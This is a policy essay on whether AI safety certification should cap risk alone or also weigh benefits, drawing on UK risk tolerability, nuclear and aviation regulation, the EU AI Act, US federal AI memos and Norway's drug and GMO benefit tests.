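| Region | Chance of death per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
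| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | The activity may go ahead if the operator has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | The regulator doesn't usually ask for more, though operators must still take any reasonably practicable precaution |

The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. HSE sets a stricter limit for the public because other people impose the risk on them. At major industrial sites, it also considers an accident that would kill 50 or more people intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once every 5,000 years. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines, to be read with common sense.

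In the tolerable region, risks must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means operators must pay for a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there, and a new valve would halve that chance. The valve would prevent an expected 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.3 over 30 years. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £600,000. If it costs £700,000, the operator could refuse to buy it under an ordinary cost-benefit test but would have to buy it under ALARP, because £700,000 is not grossly more than £600,000.

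A plant inspector can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents without knowing whether the plant's products are worth making.

The framework is not absolute. Besides the exception for special cases, HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do far better. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. In practice, then, ALARP usually determines how far a risk must be reduced. But the upper limit could matter a great deal for a technology with enormous promised benefits, because those benefits alone could not justify exceeding it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that a company that fixes its limit in advance can't so easily persuade itself afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

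### Justifying the use of radiation

Radiation protection requires somebody to judge benefit, at a step called justification. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) defines this as assessing whether the benefit of a use of radiation, to individuals or society, outweighs the harm it may do to health. A minister decides this for a whole class of practice, such as a type of reactor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) separately decides whether a particular operator may build and run a reactor on a particular site. When the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was the licensing authority, it said its decisions depended only on its view of the plant's safety.

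Even a justified practice must keep radiation doses to workers and the public within legal limits. Those limits don't apply to a patient's dose from a scan or radiotherapy, because the patient is the one who stands to benefit. The same reasoning explains why a drug regulator can weigh benefit when a nuclear inspector leaves it out. It also suggests that the right regulatory approach for an AI product depends on who would suffer if it went wrong. A tutoring app mostly affects its users, but a model that helps criminals attack a power grid endangers people who have never used it.

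Justification is a more lenient test than health technology assessment, because a reactor has to do more good than harm but doesn't have to be better value than a wind farm. Stop Sizewell C, a group that opposes a new power station in Suffolk, defends the step in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) as a way to examine the industry's claims about benefits. It may be a weak check, since ministers have in effect announced the answer they want. The UK government plans to work with its own nuclear development company to "secure an early determination" that light water reactors, the most common type, are justified. Keeping the decisions apart still protects safety, because the ONR can refuse to license a reactor that ministers have found justified.

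### Regulators with a duty to promote

Nuclear power also provides the best-known case of one body both promoting and regulating a technology. In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue its weapons programme, encourage private use of nuclear energy and protect the public from the hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, says in an official history that these duties were in many respects incompatible. It says that the AEC put weapons and promotion first, which gradually damaged its credibility and undermined public confidence in its safety programme.

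During the 1960s, more and more critics attacked the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. Congress abolished the AEC that year. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the NRC and a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, divided the AEC's work between them from January 1975.

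In a post about its origins, the NRC (2014) credits the division with making oversight credible, but it is hardly a neutral judge. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the presidential commission that investigated found that the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. Much of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and they evidently kept some of their old habits after the law changed.

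The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went through a milder version of this reform. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had been too slow to act against the airline and partly blamed this on its legal duty to promote aviation. Congress removed that duty later that year and made safety the agency's highest priority, though the law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

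Losing its promotional mandate didn't make the FAA independent of the companies it regulated. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees, and a congressional investigation found the agency's oversight badly deficient. There is a serious risk that an AI regulator would also rely on the companies it regulates for expertise, because those that build the most capable models know far more about them than any government does.

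In 1983 the US National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, considered another threat to independence, after critics suspected that federal agencies were adjusting their estimates of the danger from chemicals to suit decisions they had already made. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, distinguished risk assessment (estimating how likely and how severe a harm is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it, given the costs, benefits and politics). The report's committee advised against moving the two tasks into different agencies, although people often cite the report in favour of separation. The committee thought that assessors needed regular contact with the people who used their work, and that reorganisation couldn't remove judgement from the science. It recommended written assessments that outsiders could review.

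The AEC and the FAA are evidence against combining regulation with promotion, but a body can appraise a technology without promoting it. NICE, for example, has no duty to increase drug sales, and it turned down lecanemab. A safety body that judged worth as sceptically wouldn't have the AEC's conflict of interest, though its duty to consider benefits could become a duty to deliver them.

The UK may soon show how large that danger is. Its government intends to give the ONR a statutory objective to further its goals on growth, climate and national security. It argues that the ONR can't currently take account of the wider benefits of nuclear power, and that delay is harmful, including to the climate. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), an analysis by barristers, examines how far the reforms may weaken regulatory independence. The concern is reasonable,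 because an objective to further growth through nuclear power is close to the promotional duty that Congress removed from the US safety regulator in 1974.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes close to certifying safety without judging whether a system is worth deploying. It bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, exam marking and decisions about welfare payments, the provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. It must show that it has managed the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, used suitable data, kept proper records and made human oversight possible. The system must also be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It then carries the CE mark, which *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* describes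 as "a form of heuristic", a shortcut that lets people rely on a system without examining it themselves.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The assessment covers whether the company has dealt with the risk of discrimination and whether staff can overrule the ranking. The company doesn't have to show that the software helps employers hire better people or save money. Accuracy is the closest the assessment comes to measuring benefit, much as it is for the scan-reading software that the FDA clears. Employers decide for themselves whether the ranking software is worth buying.

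Nobody knows how well this works, because the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements will apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply to high-risk AI built into other products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

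For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the assessment itself. Its finding is neither official nor independent, so it does not count as safety certification as defined here. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved mainly in assessing biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, criticise the European Commission for treating an AI system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission conflated acceptable risk with trustworthiness. Experts, often the developer's own, judge whether a risk is acceptable before the product goes on sale. The institution that uses the system, as well as the technology, must establish and maintain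 trustworthiness over time, and citizens must be able to hold both to account. The paper discusses the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable".

Whether people trust a system is a further question. Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in public services, and none of the 33 empirical studies had participants from the EU. In one experiment, Americans recognised that algorithmic judges might be quicker and cheaper but were less willing to take a case to court if an algorithm would decide it. In another, Japanese participants trusted government chatbots less on parenting than on sorting rubbish, although the proposed Act treated neither use as high-risk.

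British government research that Laux and colleagues cite found that participants first considered the aim of a policy and whether data science would add anything to older methods. They weighed the risks only if they were satisfied on both points. If most people think this way, a certificate that covers only risk leaves out what they want to know first.

This is a reason to describe the certificate as a finding that risks are within a limit, and to stop presenting it as a general endorsement. It doesn't require the certifier to judge worth. Laux and colleagues also point out that notified bodies charge fees and that developers seem free to choose among them, which gives an assessor a financial reason to please its clients. Taking the judgement of worth away from such a body would not remove that incentive.

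### Who sets the limit

The main objection to separation is that setting a limit on risk is a value judgement. A limit of zero would rule out almost every useful product, and anyone who chooses a higher limit is deciding that some benefit is worth the remaining harm. HSE admits that the boundaries between its regions reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders". It based its limit for accidents that kill 50 people on the risk at Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. Koessler and colleagues expect anyone setting limits for frontier AI to weigh potential harms against benefits.

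A regulator can also make this judgement badly. The ONR's target for public radiation exposure from nuclear sites is 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than 1% of the 2.6 the average person in the UK receives from all sources. The UK government considers the target far too cautious and says it leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the taskforce that reviewed nuclear regulation wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable.

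People who favour separation can accept all this and still keep benefit out of the certifier's decision. Elected politicians would first consider what society gains from a whole class of activity and decide how much risk it should bear in return. The certifier would then apply that limit to each product without assessing the product's benefits. NICE's committees work similarly, applying a price per QALY that they don't set. Officials bound by a fixed limit can't relax it for a company with an exciting product, and voters know whom to blame if the limit is wrong. HSE likewise held that final judgements about tolerable risk belong to the people who bear it, with the best technical advice available.

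This answer works only if the limit is clear. An inspector can compare an estimated risk with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. It is much harder to assess whether a risk is "acceptable", the word used in the AI Act, and the assessor is usually the provider. The provider then makes the value judgement about its own product, which a separate safety decision should prevent.

Legislators could write clearer limits for some kinds of harm, such as a maximum difference between a recruitment tool's error rates for men and women. Rare disasters are harder, because nobody has reliable estimates to compare with a limit. Certifiers would have to rely heavily on expert judgement, and an expert who expects great benefits from a system may be more willing to call its risks acceptable.

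## The case for weighing risks and benefits in one decision

An expert who tolerates more danger from a promising system than from a useless one may be reasoning well. Chemotherapy can cause serious infections and infertility, and it occasionally kills. Doctors give it anyway because untreated cancer does more harm. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) uses this example to argue that doctors always judge a risk against what would happen without treatment. No doctor would prescribe the same drugs to prevent colds, even though they would be no more toxic, so a regulator can't judge from toxicity alone whether they are "safe enough".

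People who favour a single decision think the same is true of AI. They want one body to make a risk-benefit determination, which is a single judgement about whether a product's benefits justify its risks.

### Two systems and one limit

Suppose a regulator certifies any hospital AI system that causes no more than 0.5 serious harms per 10,000 uses. Two invented systems apply.

| Per 10,000 uses | System A | System B |
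|---|---|---|
| Serious harms caused | 1 | 0.2 |
| Serious harms prevented | 5 | 0 |
| Net effect | 4 fewer harms | 0.2 more harms |
| Decision under the limit | Rejected | Certified |

Over a million uses, A would have prevented a net 400 serious harms to patients, while B causes a net 20. Changing the limit doesn't help, because any limit high enough to admit A also admits B. The regulator can accept A and reject B only by considering the harms each system prevents.

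The regulator could instead count marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what would exist without it. A's marginal risk is minus 4, so it passes easily. But to calculate that figure, the regulator has to know how many harms A prevents, so it is already assessing benefit. B's marginal risk is still 0.2, so B passes too.

B may also be more useful than it appears in the table. If it saves a nurse half an hour per use, the 50,000 uses that produce one serious harm also save 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Some hospitals would accept that trade. A regulator that weighed benefits would have to decide how many hours of a nurse's time are worth one serious injury, which it would not have to do if it simply set a limit on harm.

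### Who is harmed, and who supplied the figures

If every patient faces the same odds, each is safer with A. But suppose A sends ambulances through cities by faster routes. For every 10,000 journeys, it saves five patients from serious harm, but the ambulances injure one more pedestrian. The net figure is still four, but the pedestrian never agreed to the risk and got no help from that journey. Pedestrians sometimes need ambulances too, which is a fair reply for a public service but a much weaker one for a product whose customers are richer than the people it harms.

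A regulator could give extra weight to harm suffered by bystanders. If it counted each injured pedestrian as three, A would still come out ahead, by five to three. At any weight above five, A would fail. Someone has to choose the weight, because it can't be calculated. The British tolerability framework uses a blunter method, a ceiling on risk that benefits normally can't justify exceeding.

Averages can hide the same unfairness among a system's own users. Suppose A reads scans, and all the harm falls on the tenth of patients who are least like the people in its training data. These patients account for 1,000 of every 10,000 uses and suffer the one harm, so their harm rate is 10 per 10,000, or 20 times the limit. Even if they received a full share of the benefit, A would prevent only 0.5 harms among them while causing one. These patients would be better off without A, even though its overall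 figures look excellent. To detect this, a regulator would have to repeat the calculation for each group.

The example also assumes the benefit figure is accurate. A does good on balance as long as it prevents more than one harm per 10,000 uses, so the seller could exaggerate the benefit almost fivefold without leading the regulator to the wrong decision. But if A actually prevented only 0.8 harms, it would add a net 0.2, the same as B. Sellers have an obvious reason to exaggerate, and a regulator would usually need a trial with a comparison group to detect it.

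Under a simple limit, a useless product that gets through can't cause more than 0.5 serious harms per 10,000 uses, whatever its maker promised, as long as the harm figures are reported honestly. The case for weighing risks and benefits is therefore strong where good trials exist, as they do for most new drugs. Where the only evidence of benefit is the seller's forecast, the limit is probably the better rule, even though it will sometimes reject a system like A.

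### Setting a limit and applying it

Koessler and colleagues offer a way to count benefits without relying on each seller's claims. It uses risk thresholds, which are limits fixed in advance on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Safety guidance often tells regulators to ignore benefits once a risk exceeds the upper limit. In a footnote, Koessler and colleagues suggest that this advice applies to judging a particular activity against a threshold. For defining the threshold, they write, "benefits should always be taken into account".

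In the example, the regulator could allow two serious harms per 10,000 uses for systems that diagnose emergencies, because they can save many lives, but only 0.1 for systems that do paperwork. If A diagnoses emergencies and B does paperwork, a certifier who looks only at the harm each one causes would pass A and fail B.

This works only if the products in a class bring similar benefits. An emergency system that caused one harm and prevented none would also pass. A general-purpose language model is an even harder case because it doesn't belong to any one class. The same model may help one person find a disease early and another write advertisements, so a regulator would have to set one limit for uses with very different benefits.

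According to Koessler and colleagues, whoever defines a threshold must also decide how much the cost of reducing a risk should count, and whether to err towards blocking safe products or admitting dangerous ones when the estimates are uncertain. They recommend a wider margin of safety for grave or irreversible harms. Dutch nuclear regulators, for example, allow a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, a limit 100 times as strict for ten times as many deaths.

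Few regulators seem to have weighed benefits systematically when they chose their risk limits. Most appear to have copied another industry or country. Many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, the limits Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Differences in how beneficial the industries are seem unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold range.

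Shipping is an exception. Maritime regulators developed a target ratio for how much society must gain from an activity to outweigh each expected death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. To use invented figures, if airlines earned £2 billion for every death, a shipping business that earned £10 billion a year could be allowed five expected deaths a year.

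Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI because many of its benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never appear in a company's revenue. A free tool that helped researchers find a new antibiotic might earn its developer nothing. Revenue can also exaggerate benefit. Under the ratio, a company that doubled its prices without losing customers would be allowed to cause twice as many deaths, even though the public gained nothing.

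The distinction between defining a threshold and using it is useful, but Koessler and colleagues don't apply it strictly. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, so for now they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safety measures once a model has them. Risk thresholds would help to set these. But a company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still leave it unchanged because the abilities in question "present substantial benefits". The company would then be weighing benefits again, despite its commercial interest in the product. This is one reason to take seriously Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators, who have more legitimacy and better incentives, should ideally set the risk thresholds.

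### "Reasonable" risk in the EU AI Act

European legislators had a similar argument while drafting the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call this requirement unworkable because a developer can always add one more precaution. The phrase came from European medical device law, which defines it as reducing risks as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. The Commission left this definition out of its proposal.

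Banning manufacturers from weighing costs may only hide the practice from the people checking the product, as earlier reactions in the device industry suggest. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider the cost of reducing a risk. After the standard changed, the trade group for the bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risks. One consultancy advised manufacturers who wanted to consider the economic impact of a risk to do so in a separate document, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino interpret as advice to conceal the analysis. These few reactions can't show how most manufacturers behaved.

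The European Parliament proposed in 2023 that remaining risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". It also wanted developers to weigh precautions against a system's potential benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino support this approach and explain it through the law of negligence. In common-law countries, courts deciding whether someone took reasonable care consider four things:

- how likely the harm was;
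- how severe it would be;
- what precautions would have cost;
- how far those precautions would have made the activity less useful.

Only the last requires an understanding of the activity's benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of a 5 km per hour speed limit, which would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly pointless. Similarly, the electrical instrument surgeons use to cut tissue would be gentler but useless if its power were turned down too far. A medical chatbot that refused every question about doses could never state a wrong dose, but it couldn't help a parent who had just given a child too much medicine.

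A reasonableness standard can also be stricter than a duty to take every feasible precaution. A developer might meet that duty and still have to withhold a system because its remaining risk outweighs its small benefit. If the duty were the only requirement, the developer could release the system.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge a strong objection. Even judges find it difficult to weigh such different values, and the Act would leave the job to developers, who have a commercial interest in resolving doubts in whichever way costs them less. As a remedy, Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose detailed guidance or direct involvement from regulators, and a real say for the people a system affects. Without these safeguards, weighing benefits would give a developer another argument for approving its own product. The final Act's test of acceptable risk doesn't include the Parliament's word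 "reasonably".

### Comparing AI with existing care

A public regulator could weigh the risks and benefits instead of the seller. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called in 2023 for a regulator "balancing risks and benefit". In May of that year he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before companies released it widely. The regulator would still need something to measure the benefits against.

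The Tony Blair Institute proposes judging medical AI against the care patients get now, rating each technology on how much it improves that care and how much risk it adds. The institute argues that governments usually examine the dangers of adopting a new tool closely but treat waiting as if it were safe. Voters may blame a minister when software injures a patient, but they rarely notice when a patient dies because a hospital didn't have the software. A regulator that counted only the harm a product caused would have the same bias towards refusal.

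Software with a given error rate helps most where care is scarce. Kenya has about 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, and one institute estimates that it needs more than 5,000. Suppose software misses one lung tumour in ten. For patients whose X-rays nobody would otherwise read, it finds nine in ten tumours that would have gone undetected. But a hospital where two radiologists read every X-ray might miss more tumours if it replaced them with the same software.

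The institute says its approach doesn't imply different standards of safety in different places. The rule would be the same everywhere, but the same product, with the same error rate, could pass in Nairobi and fail in London, so a regulator would need a separate finding for each setting. A government that had neglected its hospitals would also face an easier test, because almost anything would be an improvement. The comparison should therefore include other realistic ways to spend the money, such as training more staff, as well as carrying on as before. The institute replies that training enough people would take decades. That may be true of Kenya's radiologists, but it is less convincing for a shortage that a few extra hires could fix.

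Even a good framework for weighing risks and benefits needs good estimates of both. The institute cites an algorithm in San Diego that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reports that the algorithm cut deaths in hospital by 17%. Few tools have results of that kind. The institute's chart of medical AI by risk and impact rests on qualitative judgement, and the institute describes it as illustrative. It wants regulators independent of government to make the real assessments, with more monitoring after release and less reliance on checks beforehand. That could save lives if hospitals reliably collected the results and the regulator withdrew tools that failed. Otherwise, patients would bear the risk and nobody would learn whether the tools had helped.

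### What US agencies must record

The US government already requires its own agencies to consider benefit and risk together before they use certain kinds of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, set the rules in Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo's main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, which means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether somebody gets housing or a government service.

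Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Besides describing the data and planning later reviews, the assessment must cover:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, supported by measurements or a qualitative analysis and compared with the agency's existing process;
- its direct costs and any expected savings;
- its potential effects on the public's privacy and civil rights, and the effects of not using it;
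- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop it;
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

This is a modest version of value appraisal that compares the AI with existing practice. But the required practices don't include a rule that the benefits must exceed the risks. The memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), told agencies not to use AI if its benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the risks", and an independent reviewer had to check that the benefits met this standard. Agencies also had to show through testing that the AI would achieve its expected benefits. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses how much survived from the earlier policy, including the process for granting waivers, but on this point the change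 was substantial. Under the 2024 memorandum, an agency would have had to reject a system like B unless it brought some other benefit. Now an official can record that the expected benefit is small and sign anyway, although the agency must still stop using a system whose risks it can't properly reduce.

Later policies have added to M-25-21 without replacing it. In December 2025 OMB issued a memorandum on political bias in language models, telling agencies to update their procedures by March 2026 (GovExec, 2025). In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies on how to apply M-25-21 to recruitment. OPM concluded that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder,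 2026) quotes an objection from Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job by summarising and recommending candidates, without any of the required safeguards.

OPM's advice also affects what anyone will learn about benefits. Its director argued that agencies that don't adopt AI may be compromising the "efficiency and quality" of their hiring. That may be correct, but an agency that treats its hiring software as outside the high-impact category doesn't have to complete the assessment comparing the software with its old process. Short, small pilots are also exempt from the required practices, although a pilot is often the best chance to make that comparison.

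Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on particular uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that the officer could do this without independent review by the department's privacy or civil rights offices.

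M-25-21 makes the same officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency and for overseeing compliance with its safeguards. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar pair of duties. The stakes are lower when an agency buys hiring software, but an officer whose job is to increase the use of AI has a reason to accept optimistic forecasts of its benefits.

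## Proof of benefit before sale, or worth left to buyers

US federal agencies must record the benefits they expect from a high-impact AI system before using it. Most private buyers have no such duty, and the companies that sell AI rarely have to prove it is useful. Some critics of the industry want to require that proof before sale. Their opponents think the state should certify safety at most, and that buyers know better than officials what is worth having.

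Demands for proof of benefit vary in strictness. Since 1962 the FDA has required drug makers to show that a drug does what they claim. Norway went further and for half a century kept out drugs it didn't need. Norway also considers whether a genetically modified organism would benefit society.

### Products that don't work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who debate the ethics of AI too often assume that it works. Auditors of hiring software, for example, usually check whether it selects enough people from each protected group, but rarely whether its scores predict job performance. Raji and colleagues searched a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They identified 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

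| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No available data could support the prediction | Software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failure | Developers design, build or test the system badly, or leave out a safeguard | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose builders had to discard two-thirds of their records because of errors |
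| Failure after deployment | The system meets conditions or uses that its developers didn't prepare for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Communication failure | The seller overstates or misdescribes what the product can do | ScaleFactor sold "AI" bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

A collection of failures can't show what share of AI products fail, and these cases predate today's much more capable models. Better models should reduce some engineering failures, but they won't make it possible to identify criminals from their faces or stop salespeople from exaggerating.

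Raji and colleagues think functionality is an easier question than worth. People can argue about the costs and benefits of a product that works, but one that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh. They call adequate assessment of functionality "a minimum requirement for mass deployment". Yet most of the remedies they describe apply after a sale. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Goods carry an implied warranty that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. Buyers can also write performance requirements into contracts.

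In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, makes a fuller case for acting before sale. A regulator has the most power over a company that can't yet sell its product. Much AI testing looks only for dangers, so nobody has the evidence to judge whether the benefits justify them. Requiring proof of benefit also produces knowledge. Drug companies learned much of what they know about their products because they couldn't sell them otherwise. AI Now wants regulators to consider benefits to society as well as profit and growth.

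AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks FDA-style testing suits particular applications, such as software that reads scans, better than it suits the general-purpose models they are built on, which have no fixed list of uses.

Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* calls for an FDA-style agency for the most capable general models, with the burden of proof on developers. Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, credits the FDA with requiring new drugs to be at least as good as current care. This overstates the American rule, since a drug often only has to beat a placebo.

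### Norway's need clause

Norway began approving factory-made drugs before sale in 1928. According to *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019), a history based on the health authorities' archives, legislators worried less about poisons than about a "flood of bogus drugs". A drug had to be medically justified and priced in proportion to its value. A 1938 revision of the law also required that the country need the drug.

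The law never defined need. In practice, a new drug had to do something existing drugs didn't, or do the same job better or more cheaply. The director of health decided each case with a small group of physicians and pharmacists. Companies could complain and ask for a decision to be reconsidered, but they couldn't appeal on the merits. Approval lasted five years, and then the company had to make its case again.

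The clause kept many drugs off the Norwegian market. Brooks and Geyer (2016), in *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?*, report that Norway refused about 40% of applications between 1981 and 1983, and that the clause played a part in 60% of those refusals, or roughly a quarter of all applications. A survey in 1986–87 found around 2,000 brands on sale in Norway and 11,000 in Germany.

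The strongest argument for the clause comes from antibiotics. The more widely doctors prescribe an antibiotic, the faster bacteria become resistant to it. Resistance mostly harms future patients, so neither the company nor today's patient has much reason to consider it. From the mid-1960s, drug companies developed many cephalosporins, a family of fairly similar antibiotics. Norway had registered three by 1971, and by 1979 it had refused at least ten more for lack of need. The authorities required proof of safety and efficacy, but they also asked whether doctors should choose the new drug over every other antibiotic, and penicillin was usually the better choice. Researchers have cited this policy as one reason Norway has had less antibiotic resistance than most countries.

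The system depended on an exception that let doctors apply for a licence to use an unregistered drug for a particular patient. Officials seldom refused. They granted 16,000 licences in 1977, and in some large hospitals these drugs accounted for up to 20% of spending on medicines. Brooks and Geyer suggest that Norway may have been free-riding on countries that let more drugs onto the market. Norwegian doctors could not have obtained these drugs if every country had refused them.

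Norway gave up the clause to join the European single market, whose rules let regulators consider only quality, safety and efficacy. The clause stopped applying in January 1994. Health officials fought to keep it, but people Brooks and Geyer interviewed said the government cared more about saving the state alcohol monopoly. Because officials had run the system in private, few outsiders were ready to defend it.

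After Norway abolished the clause, it approved more drugs that closely resembled existing ones, but the expected surge did not happen. The market grew steadily and spending stayed low. Price controls changed at the same time, so the effect of abolishing the clause is hard to isolate. Brooks and Geyer argue that hospitals' lists of approved drugs and the state's list of drugs it would pay for took over much of the clause's role. Declining to buy drugs seems to have had a similar effect to forbidding their sale. Even antibiotic use stayed low, although habits that doctors formed under the clause may be part of the reason.

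### Norway's test of social benefit

Another Norwegian law, the Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Gene Technology Act* (1993), allows the release of a genetically modified organism only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. Officials must also give "considerable weight" to whether it will benefit society and promote sustainable development, so they can refuse an organism even if it is harmless.

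Myskja and Myhr (2020), in *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms*, defend this test, but their account shows how hard it was to get evidence. Norwegian authorities sent some applicants a list of questions about benefit and sustainability, and only one company replied. Norway was a tiny market, and answering might have encouraged larger countries to ask the same questions. The company that replied was selling carnations in new colours, and it cited the wider choice of flowers, local jobs and better wages. The country's biotechnology advisory board thought the benefit of another colour was negligible but recommended approval anyway, because a ban seemed excessive for such an insignificant product.

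Norway had banned ten modified plants by the time Myskja and Myhr wrote. Lack of social benefit was among the reasons for all ten bans, but nine also cited a risk to health or the environment. The tenth plant was a type of maize that tolerates a weedkiller banned in Norway as toxic. The government rejected it mainly on ethical grounds, since importing it would expose farm workers abroad to a risk that Norway wouldn't accept at home. Lack of benefit alone doesn't seem to have led Norway to ban any of these plants.

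Participants also disagreed about whether a modified plant had to improve on existing varieties. Many thought it did, but the environment ministry said that this was not the official interpretation. The answer determines whether a plant that is only as good as existing varieties would pass the test.

The advisory board has since changed its position. In Bioteknologirådet's *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026), 10 of its 15 members recommend abolishing the requirements on benefit, sustainability and ethics. The review found no case in which these requirements had helped a product win approval. The other five members want to keep them. According to a Norwegian government document, in 2023 a public committee unanimously supported assessing all three.

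Norway exempted field trials from the test in October 2025. The following March, its environment agency approved a trial of a blight-resistant potato, the first GMO field trial it had allowed in the law's 33 years. The exemption makes sense because developers need field trials to find out whether a crop is useful. Any requirement to prove the benefit of AI would need a similar exemption, so that a school or hospital could try a product on a small scale first.

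### The case for leaving worth to buyers

For six years, four Norwegian producers of fish feed had permission to use processed material from 19 genetically modified plants. They never used it, because they feared that customers would reject the salmon. A feed importer told Myskja and Myhr that unmodified soy cost 7–10% more. The producers may have misjudged the public, but they had more reason than any official to judge it correctly.

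Critics of an "FDA for AI" also argue that a single regulator would need to know almost everything. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that AI is used in every industry, and that the people who understand its risks in transport or policing already work in dozens of separate agencies. People also disagree about how to trade accuracy against privacy or safety, and the paper says that science can't determine the correct ranking of these values.

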